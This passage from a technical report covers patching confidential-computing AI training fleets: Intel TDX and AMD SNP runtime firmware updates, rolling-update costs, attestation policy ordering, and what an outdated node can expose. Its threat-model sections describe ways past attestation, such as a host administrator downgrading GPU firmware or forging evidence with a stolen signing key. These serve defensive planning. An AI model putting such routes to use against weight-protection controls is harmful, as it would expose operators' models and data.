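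#### When the update fails

Gao (2026), in *[PATCH v10 25/25] x86/virt/tdx*, writes that if the administrator picks an incompatible or corrupt image, every confidential guest on the host dies, and the host can't run new ones until it reboots. Because of this risk, the kernel documentation Gao supplied tells administrators to validate an update before applying it.

Under Intel's specification, if the new module can't restore the saved state, the host can have the loader install another module, and the guests survive if that succeeds. The Linux description doesn't include this option, so an operator should plan for losing the node.

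Losing the node sends the whole job back to its last checkpoint, as a hardware failure does. Updating just after a checkpoint reduces the repeated work to minutes. No public figure exists for how often these updates fail.

#### Has Linux adopted it?

On 15 June 2026, Hansen (2026), in *[GIT PULL] x86/tdx for 7.2-rc1* asked Linus Torvalds to include the module update code in Linux 7.2, and the code is now in the mainline kernel. Linux 7.2 should support runtime updates unless the developers withdrew the code during testing. Servers often run older kernels from a distribution, so operators need to check whether theirs supports runtime updates.

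The adopted code differs from Gao's May series. The pull request's commit list lacks the patch that rejected updates during sensitive phases and the one that documented the compatibility criteria. Until the kernel rejects updates during sensitive phases, an operator shouldn't start a guest on a host that is about to update. This is easy to avoid in a fleet with one guest per server, unless a crash makes many guests restart during a rollout.

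### Provisional firmware on AMD

An AMD host can replace the SNP firmware while SEV-SNP guests are running. In a September 2025 conference talk, *Supporting SEV firmware hotload in KVM*, Kalra and Kaplan said that cloud providers want this feature so they can install security fixes without disturbing customers.

AMD adds a trial period that Intel's process lacks. The host loads the new firmware provisionally, observes it, and either commits to it or returns to the old version. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, committing prevents any return to an earlier version and raises the reported version to match the installed firmware. The host can set the reported version separately.

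The table shows one server's SNP firmware update from SVN 23 to SVN 24, as seen by a guest that started before the update.

| State of the host | Launch | Current | Committed | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 23 | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| New firmware loaded provisionally | 23 | 24 | 23 | 23 |
| Update committed | 23 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Update committed, reported version held back | 23 | 24 | 24 | 23 |

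The reported version is never higher than the committed version, which is never higher than the current version. Otherwise, a host could report version 24 before committing it, and a verifier might release a key based on firmware that the host removed a minute later.

During the trial period, a verifier that requires a current version of at least 24 admits a host that can still go back to 23, whereas requiring a committed version of at least 24 excludes it. If a host has committed 24 but its reported version is held below that, a minimum of 24 on the committed version admits it and the same minimum on the reported version doesn't. The committed version is therefore the best guide to whether a fix will stay in place, although the verifier has to trust the firmware to give the correct value.

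One reason to hold back the reported version is that AMD's key service may need time to provide certificates for a new version, according to *AMD SEV-SNP*.

#### The April 2026 patches

Linux support for these updates was still a proposal in spring 2026. On 30 April, Tycho Andersen of AMD posted six patches as a request for comments, which developers use to get feedback before asking for adoption. The patches replace an implementation that Glaze posted in 2024. The new implementation is simpler because, from version 1.58 of AMD's specification onward, the host no longer has to update a page of data for each guest after a firmware change.

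The patch in Andersen (2026), *[RFC v1 6/6] crypto/ccp* always loads firmware provisionally and leaves the commit to the administrator. If the new image hasn't been committed, the administrator can go back by loading the old one in the same way. The firmware rejects an image that is below the committed version, has a bad signature or would lower the SVN. It can also reject an image that is too far from the installed version, and the host then has to shut the firmware down before loading that image.

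Failures during the update lead to different amounts of damage:

- If the firmware reports that the update failed, it has already restored itself, and the host continues as before.
- If it reports that a restore is required, it accepts nothing except another firmware load. The administrator has to supply the old image, because the kernel doesn't keep a copy.
- If it reports that the hardware is unsafe, AMD recommends a reboot, which ends every guest.

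An operator should therefore store the old image on every host before starting. A firmware bug makes updates that cross version 1.58.03 time out even when they succeed, so Andersen's code checks whether the security processor still responds before concluding that it has failed.

The patches also refuse to update while guests that use AMD's older memory encryption are running. This shouldn't affect a training host with only SEV-SNP guests, but it can affect a general cloud server. Andersen's cover letter, *[RFC v1 0/6] Implement SNP DOWNLOAD_FIRMWARE_EX support*, mentions a race condition that the patches don't fix. Before updating AMD firmware underneath a long run, an operator would need to know how the developers resolved it.

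This method replaces only the SNP firmware. The security processor's boot loader and operating system usually come with the server's BIOS image, so fixes for them need a restart, as Intel's BIOS fixes do.

### Should a tenant trust a host that can do this?

Runtime updates let the host replace the code that protects a guest from the host. When a server reboots, the key service checks the new version before the guest receives any secrets, but during a runtime update the guest already holds secrets when the new code takes control, and no one has checked that code yet.

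In the cover letter, Gao summarises two objections from earlier discussions. A malicious host might deliberately load an insecure module, and a "theoretical paranoid tenant" might want to audit each update and distrust the host until the audit is complete. Gao thinks a developer named Alex has already answered both objections, and adds that users outside the cloud don't have these concerns because they control their own hosts.

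There is a good case for allowing module updates without a reboot. The host can't load a module of its own, because the loader accepts only modules signed by Intel, whose code the tenant already trusts. Every new quote includes the current version, so the host can't hide the change from a tenant that requests one. Requiring a reboot for every fix may also be worse, because an operator in the middle of a 90-day run would be tempted to leave a known flaw unpatched until the end.

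The objection is strongest for a tenant that wants to approve code before it runs. The tenant can set a maximum version in its policy and re-attest every hour, but an unapproved module may still control the guest for up to an hour before the check fails. AMD's launch setting doesn't help either, because it sets a minimum version for the guest's life and doesn't limit newer releases.

Live migration, in which a provider moves a running guest to another server, raises the same problem. According to *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration*, the guest isn't told when a move changes the TCB beneath it. Migration also relies on a helper program and on a policy that the platform's owner writes. Intel's architecture doesn't authenticate the helper or restrict the policy, so the assessment advises customers to review both. Nodes with GPUs are less exposed, because providers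 generally can't move the contents of GPU memory along with the guest.

Gao's point about users outside the cloud is weaker for an attested training fleet. A laboratory that owns its servers may require attestation because it doesn't want to rely on its own administrators. An insider who controls a host is then in the same position as a dishonest cloud provider.

One of Gao's patches described runtime updates as an "update at your own risk" operation and left compatibility to software on the host. In a May review, *Re*, Hansen (2026) complained that the text was hard to parse and asked what it meant for end users, whom they depended on to get the update right, and what would happen if it went wrong. The adopted documentation makes the administrator's tools responsible for choosing and checking the update. If they get it wrong, the tenant loses its running guests, but the mistake doesn't by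 itself reveal the guests' contents.

For most training runs, the sensible compromise is to allow runtime updates, re-attest on a timer, and list the operator's approved versions in the policy. A tenant that can't accept unapproved code running for an hour would have to forbid runtime updates by contract, since tenants can't refuse an update through the hardware.

### GPU firmware and drivers

The host can replace the TDX module while a job is running, but it can't replace GPU software that way. This account is based on NVIDIA's documents and general server practice.

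To install a new GPU driver and the GPU firmware that comes with it, the operator either stops the training process on the node and replaces the driver, or restarts the guest with a new image. Either way, the GPUs lose their share of the weights and optimizer state, and they have to pass attestation again before the node reloads both from a checkpoint.

VBIOS and NVSwitch firmware take longer to update because the host has to rewrite flash memory on the GPU board and reset the hardware. NVIDIA's multi-GPU confidential setup assigns all of a host's GPUs to one guest, so that guest has to shut down first. A network card also needs a reset to start new firmware, and the reset breaks its connections to the other nodes and stalls a synchronous job.

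If a BIOS fix already requires a restart, the operator can flash the GPU tray and network cards during the same outage. The operator should first check that the guest's driver supports the new VBIOS. Otherwise, the node's GPUs may fail to start in confidential mode even with every fix installed.

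## The order and cost of a rolling update

Installing a BIOS fix or a new VBIOS takes a node out of the training job, and the node must pass attestation again before it returns. In a fleet of thousands, the operator has to decide how many nodes leave at once, when they leave, and when the verifier's policy changes. The recommended order comes from an industry group that had application software in mind. The figures on interruptions come from AI developers' papers about their own training runs, and the account of fleet practice comes mostly from Meta. None of this evidence concerns an attested training fleet, so the 2,000-node example below is calculated from stated assumptions.

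### Accepting both versions during the rollout

The safe order is to change the policy, then the nodes, then the policy again. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Confidential Workload Upgrade Governance* (2025) recommends that the verifier accept both the old and the new version for as long as the two coexist. Applied to firmware in a training fleet, the steps are:

1. The operator obtains the new release's reference values and tests them on one updated node outside the job.
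2. It adds the new values to the policy and keeps the old ones.
3. It updates the nodes in waves, and each node attests before it rejoins the job.
4. Once every node has the new release, including spares and nodes away for repair, it removes the old values.
5. If the rollout fails, it stops the waves, returns the updated nodes to the old release, and then removes the new values.

Steps 2 and 4 depend on the acceptance rule. An exact match or an approved list needs a new entry in step 2. A minimum SVN already admits the new release, so the operator only has to confirm that no maximum blocks it, then raise the minimum in step 4. For guest images, NVIDIA's *Validated Configuration Profile Template*, a form for recording a tested confidential-computing setup, requires the operator to register the image's digest as a reference value before any production key release. It also lists cases that must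 fail, such as a modified image, a GPU outside confidential mode and expired collateral. Repeating those tests after every policy change would catch a rule that someone loosened too far while adding the new version.

| Mistake | Effect |
|---|---|
| Nodes update before an exact-match policy lists the new release | Every updated node fails attestation, and one wave can use up all the spares |
| The operator removes the old values during the rollout | Nodes on the old release keep training but can't rejoin after a crash |
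| The operator never removes the old values | A repaired board can bring the flawed release back into the job |
| The operator removes the new values before the updated nodes go back | Those nodes fail at their next attestation |

The Confidential Computing Consortium warns about the second mistake, which is hard to notice when it happens. Suppose the operator updates 40 nodes at a time and removes the old values after wave 20, when only 800 of the 2,000 nodes have the new release. The job keeps running because removing a value doesn't evict a node that has already passed attestation. Hours later an unrelated GPU fails, every node has to attest again, and the 1,200 nodes still on the old release get no key.

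The last mistake comes from reading the guidance too literally. The Consortium describes removing the new version from the policy directly after starting the rollback. If a fleet needs a day to move its updated nodes back, the new values have to stay in the policy for that day.

### Canary waves and the point of no return

A canary wave is a small first group of nodes that receives a release before the rest of the fleet. It works well against faults that hit every updated node, such as a crash in the training software, but it can miss rarer ones. If a release disables a share p of the nodes that install it, a canary wave of n nodes has a (1 − p)^n chance of showing no failures. For a 2% fault and a wave of 40 nodes, that chance is about 45%. The same fault would disable about 40 of 2,000 nodes by the end of the rollout, which is the entire spare pool in the example below. With three waves,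 or 120 nodes, the chance of missing it falls to 9%.

A canary wave should include each hardware variant in the fleet. In its release notes for the GB300 rack, NVIDIA (2026) warns that release 1.0.6 includes a BIOS that doesn't support memory modules from Micron and Hynix without a separate patch, so unpatched nodes with those modules won't boot. A wave in which every node had another maker's memory would have missed the problem.

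Some faults take longer to appear than any reasonable canary period. The same notes describe GPU driver hangs after about 67 days of uptime, and NVIDIA fixed these in the VBIOS. An operator that froze all firmware for a 90-day run would have hit this fault around day 67, possibly on many nodes at once if they had booted together.

A canary wave helps most when the operator can still roll back the update. An operator can roll back application software by relaunching the old image, but firmware may not allow a rollback. On AMD servers, the operator can't roll back after committing the new firmware, so canary nodes should run it uncommitted until the operator is satisfied. Hopper boards have no such trial period at bundle 1.8.0, so the operator can't roll back even the first node after flashing it.

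Past that point, step 5 no longer works for the updated nodes. If the operator stops the rollout anyway, it has to keep the new values in the policy indefinitely or give up those nodes.

A vendor can also move a version number backwards on purpose. Release 1.0.6 for the GB300 returns the BIOS to an earlier version, apparently because of processor lockups. A policy that set its minimum to the BIOS version that 1.0.6 replaced would reject every node that installed 1.0.6. The release notes give the BIOS version as 02.05.05 in the warning but 02.05.06 in the list of components. NVIDIA ships signed CoRIM files with the firmware bundles, and an operator should take the reference value from those.

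### Why every wave stops the whole job

Rolling updates are standard for web services because taking 2% of the servers offline to update removes only about 2% of capacity, and the other servers keep running. In a synchronous training job, replacing even one node normally means restarting the whole job, so the training time lost to a rollout depends on the number of waves and hardly at all on their size.

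Suppose a job runs on 2,000 nodes and the operator has 40 more as spares. Updating a node takes 45 minutes, and restarting the job takes 10. The operator updates the 40 spares while the job runs, restarts the job with the spares in place of 40 old nodes, updates the nodes that came out, and repeats. Replacing all 2,000 nodes takes 50 restarts, which leave the fleet idle for a total of 500 minutes, or about 16,700 node-hours. If the operator instead stops the job once and updates every node at the same time, the fleet is idle for 45 + 10 = 55 minutes, or about 1,800 node-hours.

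In general, if an update takes u minutes and a restart takes r, W forced waves lose W × r minutes and a full stop loses u + r. The full stop loses less time when W exceeds 1 + u/r, which is 5.5 here. Five waves would lose slightly less time than the full stop but would need 400 spares.

Published restart times support the 10-minute assumption. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 103 recoveries in a 21.9-day pretraining run. The median time to the first resumed step was 9.7 minutes, with 5.5 minutes spent detecting the failure, shutting down and rescheduling, and 4.2 minutes initializing the training software. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports restart times of up to 10 minutes at Meta on a job of about 100,000 GPUs. Neither breakdown includes attestation or the launch of confidential virtual machines. An attested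 fleet can avoid part of that extra time by having the updated spares start their guests, attest and obtain their keys while the old job is still running. This also exposes a wrong reference value before it can delay a restart.

If a job has to repeat the steps since its last checkpoint, it loses that time on top of the restart time. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) measured the time lost to repeated steps on a cluster of 504 GPUs and found a mean of 0.98 hours across 23 runs that ended abnormally.

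If the operator forced 50 restarts without saving first and lost that much each time, it would repeat 49 hours of training on top of the 500 minutes. It can avoid this because the restarts are planned. *TrainMover* (2024) separates planned interruptions, such as maintenance, from unexpected ones. The system gets notice of a planned interruption, so the training software can save a checkpoint and stop immediately afterwards.

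### Waiting for restarts that happen anyway

Large jobs often restart on their own, and a wave that waits for one of those restarts adds almost no lost training time. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions during 54 days of pretraining on 16,000 GPUs. At eight GPUs per server, that job used about 2,000 servers, the same number as in the example.

Of the 466 interruptions, 47 were planned. Those included firmware upgrades but also changes to the configuration or dataset, so the number caused by firmware alone is unknown. The other 419 were unexpected, and 32 of them were unplanned maintenance on individual hosts. According to the paper, automated maintenance, such as firmware and Linux kernel upgrades, interrupted training at least once a day. The 47 planned interruptions average 0.87 a day, but adding the 32 unplanned maintenance events brings the average to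 about 1.5. Even so, the run spent more than 90% of its time on useful training.

At 466 interruptions in 54 days, the job restarts 8.6 times a day, so 50 waves, one per restart, take about 5.8 days. If the operator used only the planned interruptions, they would take about 57 days.

The figure of 5.8 days is optimistic because it assumes that 40 updated nodes are ready at every restart. Restarts come 167 minutes apart on average, but at irregular intervals, and if one comes within 45 minutes of the previous one, the spares are still updating. If interruptions arrive at random, each wave takes 45 minutes of updating plus an average wait of 167 minutes, so fifty waves take 7.4 days. The fleet is in version skew for all of that time, and the verifier has to accept the old release throughout. The Consortium notes that some organizations' controls set a fixed and sometimes short deadline for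 patching high-impact vulnerabilities. This schedule would miss a seven-day deadline.

Spares also replace failed nodes. At the Llama 3 rate, 13 or 14 interruptions would occur during the fifty 45-minute updates. If all 40 spares were updating and each of those interruptions needed a replacement, the job would wait about 22 minutes each time, or five hours in total, which is more than five times the time lost to the full stop. Keeping ten spares in reserve prevents most of this waiting, but the update then takes 67 waves of 30 nodes, with almost ten days of skew.

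#### Newer and larger runs

Training hardware has become more reliable, which slows a rollout that depends on failures. Salpekar and colleagues counted 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day on a recurring Meta job with about 32,000 GPUs, while Llama 3 training had about 3.9 unexpected interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. At the newer rate, a 2,000-node job restarts 4.6 times a day and needs almost 11 days for 50 waves, or more than 12 if interruptions arrive at random. The *Beam* run recovered 4.7 times a day, which gives nearly the same rollout time.

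Salpekar and colleagues put the failure rate at 100,000 GPUs at one every 18 minutes, so a job that needs 10 minutes to restart trains for only 8 of those minutes, or 44% of the time. The 32,000-GPU job's failure rate per server would imply a failure only about every 50 minutes at this scale. With 2% spares, 50 waves would take a little over two days, mostly spent on the updates themselves. But two or three failures would occur during each update, so the operator would need a large separate reserve for failures.

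Meta addresses the restart problem by dividing the job into replicas, each with thousands of GPUs and its own share of the data. When a server fails, only its replica restarts, and the others keep training. On 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall from 10 minutes to 3 and raised effective training time to 80%. The number of active replicas varies from step to step, but tests on 256 GPUs suggested that this doesn't noticeably harm the finished model.

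The same design would let an operator update one replica at a time, but it wouldn't save much compute. Suppose the 2,000 nodes form ten replicas of 200. Each node is still out for 45 minutes, so the updates take as many node-hours as they do in a full stop. If each returning replica also stalls the job for three minutes, the total is equivalent to idling the whole fleet for 75 minutes, compared with 55 for a full stop. But training never stops for long, and a bad release disables a tenth of the job instead of all of it.

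*PHOENIX* (2026) proposes swapping a failed node into a running job without restarting the rest or repeating work. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6*, a paper on the network in OpenAI's training clusters, mentions in passing that failed nodes can already be removed from running jobs without global coordination. To complete a swap, the updated node still has to attest, load its share of the weights and join the job. If such methods become normal, each wave will disrupt training less, but the full restarts that now hide the waves will also become rarer.

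Small jobs have the opposite problem. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training a 65-billion-parameter model on 60 nodes, with four in reserve and hardware problems almost every week. Updating four nodes at each failure would take 15 waves, or about three and a half months. A job of that size should stop once and update every node.

#### Comparing the plans

The table compares the plans for the 2,000-node job, assuming that the operator saves a checkpoint before each planned stop.

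| Plan | Idle time for the whole fleet | Time in version skew |
|---|---|---|
| One full stop | 55 minutes | None |
| 50 forced waves | 500 minutes | About a day and a half |
| 50 waves at ordinary restarts, 8.6 a day | Close to none | 5.8 to 7.4 days |
| 50 waves at ordinary restarts, 4.6 a day | Close to none | 11 to 12 days |
| Three canary waves at ordinary restarts, a day of observation, then a full stop | 55 minutes | One to two days |

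By this arithmetic, forced waves are the worst choice, because they cost nine times as much as the full stop and still leave the fleet mixed for more than a day. The last plan is probably best for a security fix that can wait a day, because it lets the operator test the new release on 120 nodes and removes the old one from the fleet soon afterwards. Waves at ordinary restarts suit releases that fix only reliability problems, for which a week or two of mixed versions does little harm.

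With the full stop, if more than 40 nodes fail to come back from the update, the job can't restart at full size until technicians repair some of them, and the whole fleet sits idle until then. The table doesn't show this risk, which the canary waves reduce but don't eliminate.

### Maintenance trains

Meta normally updates its AI clusters with "maintenance trains" instead of stopping a whole cluster at once. A train takes a small group of servers out of production, installs every upgrade that applies to them, returns them and moves on to the next group. It visits the entire fleet within a guaranteed time, and all capacity except one group stays available around the clock. Meta (2024) explains that smaller operators can often upgrade a whole cluster in one maintenance window, but that doing so in its own large and varied fleet would be risky and impractical.

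Meta's reasons only partly apply to a fleet used for a single run. Meta's clusters served thousands of jobs a day from hundreds of teams, and some of those jobs could never pause, so stopping everything would have disrupted teams that had nothing to do with the upgrade. A laboratory running one job on 2,000 nodes doesn't have that problem, but it shares Meta's worry about a bad release reaching every server at once.

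The size of the group, which Meta calls a maintenance domain, involves the same trade-off as the number of waves. Larger domains interrupt jobs less often but require more servers in reserve. Meta chose the size with its AI teams and gives services a way to avoid a train's interruptions where possible.

Several upgrades are usually in progress at once. Meta counted more than 30 maintenance operations and 50 updated components, along with thousands of disruptive tasks on AI hosts every day. In an attested fleet, each overlapping upgrade adds version combinations to the approved list. Maintenance trains help by installing everything available at each visit, so all servers receive updates in the same order.

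Meta's scheduling system, OpsPlanner, sequences overlapping operations and ensures that a server has the right upgrades before it returns to production. An attested fleet could run its attestation check at the same point. OpsPlanner also keeps separate buffers of servers for planned maintenance and for failures, and the trains stop automatically if either buffer runs out. In the 2,000-node example, that rule would halt the rollout before the spares reached zero.

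An abstract for a talk at @Scale, an engineering conference, describes rolling updates of kernel drivers and firmware across a fleet of hundreds of thousands of GPUs. The team worked with NVIDIA on deep health checks so that it could roll out critical upgrades continuously. These checks are useful alongside attestation because a node can report the right firmware while one of its GPUs is failing.

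Operators who rent their servers have less control over rolling updates because they can't schedule the provider's firmware waves. In *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers*, NVIDIA engineers Hoffman and Smith (2026) draw on two years of running rented GPU fleets in several regions. They warn that cloud providers present capacity as uniform when the underlying hardware varies and has "invisible" states. Customers can detect some firmware updates by recording the versions in each node's attestation evidence and watching for changes.

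Network switches are easier to update during a run than servers, because other switches can carry the traffic, whereas no other node holds the part of the model that a rebooting server was working on. OpenAI's newer training clusters spread each transfer over hundreds of paths and drop any path that loses data. *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) reports that OpenAI rebooted four switches in the network's second tier while training a recent frontier model, and that its operations staff didn't need to coordinate with the training teams.

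### Versions that have to match across the job

A rolling update assumes that old and new versions can work together in one job, but some software doesn't allow this. Meta's rule is to keep the upper layers identical on every server in a job and to upgrade the lower layers gradually. The upper layers include CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running programs on GPUs, and are packaged in the job's container, which restarts quickly. Lower layers can take hours to install or need a reboot. Meta reports that hard incompatibilities are rare outside the CUDA version, but that consistency across a cluster is still highly important for debugging and avoiding serious incidents. Moving to a new CUDA version may require first installing a new driver on all of the capacity.

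On a confidential node, this line falls in a different place because the GPU driver loads inside the guest. The driver, CUDA and the communication library can all be part of one measured guest image, so the operator can keep them identical across the job by giving every node the same image at a restart. The BIOS, TDX module, VBIOS and network card firmware stay below the line and can change in waves.

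Some programs inside a node must have exactly matching versions, such as the NVIDIA driver and Fabric Manager, the NVIDIA program that sets up the links between GPUs. DigitalOcean's *How do I fix a "system not initialized" error on multi-GPU Droplets?* shows a server where multi-GPU work won't start because the driver is version 535.216.01 and Fabric Manager is 535.230.02. DigitalOcean says this commonly happens when someone updates packages without restarting or reloading the driver. A measured guest image that contains both programs avoids the mismatch, provided nobody updates packages inside the running guest.

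Communication libraries also have version requirements. NCCL, NVIDIA's library for exchanging data between GPUs, works with a networking add-on on some of Google's machines. Google Cloud's compatibility table for the add-on lists the supported NCCL versions and the minimum driver and CUDA versions for each machine series. A job that spans two series needs either one guest image that meets the requirements of both or two images with compatible NCCL versions.

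On rack-sized systems, firmware has to match across the whole rack. NVIDIA's GB300 rack connects 72 GPUs through shared switches. Under the notes for release 1.0.6, operators should upgrade every compute node and switch in the rack. A partly upgraded rack may behave unexpectedly when it recovers from a link fault. The smallest possible wave is therefore one rack. The 16,000 GPUs in the example would fill about 222 racks, and the spare pool of 320 GPUs would fill four, with 32 GPUs left over. Replacing four racks at a time takes 56 waves.

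These constraints determine the order when several parts have to change together. Suppose a new CUDA version needs a 580-series driver, which in turn needs a newer VBIOS in confidential mode. The operator first confirms that the current driver also works with the new VBIOS, then flashes the VBIOS in waves while keeping the old guest image. Once every node has the new VBIOS, one restart moves the whole job to the new image. During the rollout, the approved list needs to include the old VBIOS with the old image, the new VBIOS with the old image, and the new VBIOS with the new image, but it should never include the old VBIOS with the new image. The new VBIOS with the old image should stay on the list until the new image has run long enough to trust, so that the operator can relaunch the old image even where the hardware blocks a return to the old VBIOS.

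## What one outdated node can expose

During a rollout, the verifier accepts nodes with flaws that the new release fixes, sometimes for more than a week. The weakest-link argument holds that one such node endangers the secrets of the whole run:

1. Every node that the verifier accepts receives secrets of the run.
2. An attacker who exploits a flaw in a node's old firmware can read those secrets.
3. The run is therefore only as confidential as the oldest version that the verifier accepts.

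One outdated node can expose the whole run if every node receives the same keys and the attacker can exploit the flaw in its firmware. If either condition fails, less of the run is exposed.

Published guidance on key release mostly concerns inference, in which a finished model answers requests. NVIDIA's *Scope* limits its reference architecture to inference. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, a model provider encrypts the model and releases the key only to an approved image on approved hardware. An inference server usually needs the whole model, so one key per model is a natural choice, but a training node often needs only part of it. The discussion of training nodes below is based on general practice and arithmetic, and the discussion of key services is based on their documentation.

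### What a node holds

Training software can divide work among nodes in several ways. In data parallelism, nodes hold copies of the same weights and work on different data. Sharded data parallelism spreads the stored weights over a group of nodes, and each GPU collects a layer's full weights just before it computes with them. Tensor parallelism cuts every layer into slices, while pipeline parallelism gives each node a block of consecutive layers.

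The table applies each method to a 2,000-node job. In the last three rows, each copy of the model spans 16 nodes, so the job has 125 copies.

| Method | Weights in one node's memory | Training text it processes during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism, whole model on each node | All | 1/2,000 |
| Sharded data parallelism | A sixteenth in storage, but all of them pass through at every step | 1/2,000 |
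| Tensor parallelism | A sixteenth of every layer | 1/125 |
| Pipeline parallelism | A sixteenth of the layers, each complete | 1/125 at the two ends of the pipeline, intermediate results elsewhere |

Large runs often combine tensor parallelism inside a node with pipeline parallelism across nodes and data parallelism across copies of the model. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes 2 terabytes, so if each copy is split evenly across 16 nodes, one node holds 125 gigabytes of weights. An attacker can't run the model with those weights alone.

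Shared keys remove this limit. A node needs a key to read its part of the checkpoint after a restart, and if one key encrypts the whole checkpoint, that key also decrypts the other fifteen parts. Checkpoints usually sit on storage outside the trusted computing base, where a host administrator may be able to copy the files. One compromised node is then enough to decrypt the whole model and any later checkpoint under the same key, even if the node is updated afterwards.

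A node may process less than 1% of the training text, but a shared data key decrypts all of it.

Network encryption keys are a third exposure. Asad and Grunseid describe protection for data on the CPU, on the bus to the GPUs, in GPU memory and on the links between GPUs in one server. Traffic between servers needs its own encryption. If the whole fleet uses one network key, an attacker who takes it from one node can decrypt all traffic recorded on the network. With a separate key for each pair of nodes, the attacker can decrypt only that node's traffic.

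A node can also collect parts of the model over time. If the scheduler assigns the 16 parts at random at every restart, a node needs about 54 restarts on average to have held them all. At the Llama 3 rate of 8.6 restarts a day, that takes just over six days. The parts wouldn't fit together exactly because they would come from different points in training. Keeping each node on the same part across restarts prevents it from collecting the others.

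### What old firmware lets an attacker read

According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), the H100's design assumes attackers who may have remote or physical access to the host and may control its operating system and start-up firmware. A neighbouring virtual machine or a program inside the guest can also exploit some firmware flaws.

| Attacker's position | What it allows | Relevance to a training fleet |
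|---|---|---|
| Administrator of the host, or an intruder with the same control | Flashing firmware, changing GPU settings, copying encrypted files and traffic | Applies to every rented node, and to owned nodes if the operator distrusts its own staff |
| Physical access | Recording signals on the bus between CPU and GPU | Depends on who can enter the data centre |
| Neighbouring virtual machine | Running code on the same processor | No other tenant if one guest fills the server, but the host's owner can start a second guest |
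| Program inside the guest | Attacking the CPU's firmware from within | Can often read the node's secrets already |

Severity ratings can understate the risk of a flaw on a confidential node. A flaw usually scores lower if the attacker needs administrator rights on the host. That makes sense for an ordinary server, but a confidential node's protection is supposed to keep the host administrator out.

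Physical attacks are a weaker reason to reject old firmware. Some exploit the hardware's design, which no update can fix, so a current node is as exposed to them as an outdated one. Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's threat model also excludes attacks that open the GPU package to probe the connection between the processor cores and their memory.

What the attacker can read depends on which component has the flaw. A flaw in the TDX module or AMD's SNP firmware can expose the guest's memory, which normally holds the checkpoint and data keys. It also holds the shared secret from which the encryption keys for GPU traffic are derived. That traffic passes through a staging buffer in memory, which the host can read but which holds only encrypted data. If outdated CPU firmware let the host obtain the derived keys, it could decrypt weights as they pass through the buffer to a checkpoint, even if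 the GPU were fully patched.

A flaw in the GPU's firmware threatens the weights more directly. According to Gu and colleagues, the H100 doesn't encrypt its memory during use. Access controls keep the host out of a protected region that can cover about 90% of that memory, so a flaw that opens the region exposes unencrypted weights. If the guest decrypts checkpoints on the CPU, the attacker can't reach the checkpoint key and gets only the weights on that node, which make up the whole model under the two forms of data parallelism.

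GPU memory can also hold data and keys after a guest shuts down, so a security processor on the GPU has to erase it before a host administrator assigns the GPU to another virtual machine. If old firmware does this badly, a node can leak secrets just after it leaves the job for an update. The training software can reduce the risk by overwriting weights and keys before it exits.

The most damaging flaws reveal the key that signs a CPU's attestation evidence. An attacker with that key can forge evidence on a machine that has no protection, without touching any node in the job. On AMD servers, a stolen key for SNP firmware 23 can't sign for version 24, so requiring a reported version of at least 24 blocks the forger. If the policy still accepts 23, the forger could get any secret released to nodes at that level.

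Other flaws only let an attacker crash the server. The operator may lose training time, but the crash doesn't reveal any information.

### Why the oldest accepted version matters

An attacker who controls the host may be able to create an outdated node by downgrading a current one. Gu and colleagues assume that a host administrator can flash the GPU's VBIOS. The GPU checks that NVIDIA signed the firmware, but a valid signature doesn't show that the release is free of flaws or that NVIDIA hasn't revoked it. Where the hardware allows a downgrade, the administrator can install an older genuine release on a current node, and the node passes attestation if the policy still accepts that release.

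A fleet with every node up to date is therefore exposed if the operator forgot to remove the old reference values. Hardware that blocks downgrades closes this route on updated machines, but the administrator can still bring in an older one.

The argument is weaker when the intruder controls a few hosts and can't change their firmware. One of those hosts must then already be outdated, and what the intruder can learn from it depends on the keys it holds.

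Separate keys for each part of the model don't help much if the attacker controls many outdated nodes. Suppose the 2,000 nodes run 125 copies of a model, each split into 16 parts with one part per node, and the scheduler places 40 outdated nodes at random. On average, those 40 nodes hold almost 15 of the 16 parts. With 200 outdated nodes, the chance that any part is missing is about 1 in 50,000. A cloud provider that controls all 200 hosts could assemble the model without a shared checkpoint key if it can read GPU memory on each.

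### Keys that require a minimum version

An operator can limit what an outdated node receives by setting different conditions for different keys. Trustee, the Confidential Containers project's open-source verifier and key service, supports this with two kinds of policy. According to Confidential Containers' *Policies*, an attestation policy compares evidence with reference values and produces a graded result, and a resource policy determines which secrets that result allows the node to receive. The resource policy takes both the result and the path of the requested secret as input, so an operator can set stricter requirements for some secrets than for others.

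During a training run, the operator could encrypt each checkpoint under a new key and, when a fix arrives, raise the minimum firmware version a node needs to receive new keys. If the operator raises it on day 40 of a 90-day run, an attacker who compromised an outdated node earlier may have the model as of day 40, but can't use the node's old keys to read the checkpoints from the remaining 50 days. The node can still leak weights from its memory until it leaves the job.

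Outdated nodes can't load the latest checkpoint at the next restart, but public-key encryption at least lets them keep writing checkpoints. A node can encrypt its part with a fresh random key, then encrypt that key to the key service's public key. It needs a key that opens other nodes' parts only when it loads a checkpoint, and it can erase that key afterwards. The operator would have to build this into its training software.

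AMD's firmware can also derive a key from the chip and a TCB version, so a server rolled back to an older version can't recover data it protected under the newer one. This works for a checkpoint copy on a node's own disk, but not for a checkpoint that other nodes must read, because the key normally belongs to one chip.

Trustee doesn't enforce a minimum firmware version by default. Its default resource policy releases secrets to any genuine confidential guest, and Confidential Containers warns that this policy guarantees nothing about the TCB. The stricter built-in option requires an "affirming" result, the best grade. The project's sample rule for this checks only the CPU's result, so an operator who copies it into a GPU fleet also has to add a condition for the GPUs.

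Even an affirming result depends on the attestation policy. Red Hat's *配置信任值、策略和 secret*, the Chinese edition of its guide to configuring an older Trustee release, contains a sample policy. On AMD servers, the sample checks whether each of the four version numbers appears in its own list. Like per-component minimums, separate lists that admit one server with only the new microcode and another with only the new firmware also admit a server with neither. On Intel servers, the sample's checks of the TCB status and advisories are commented out, so a node that Intel lists as OutOfDate can pass if the module values match.

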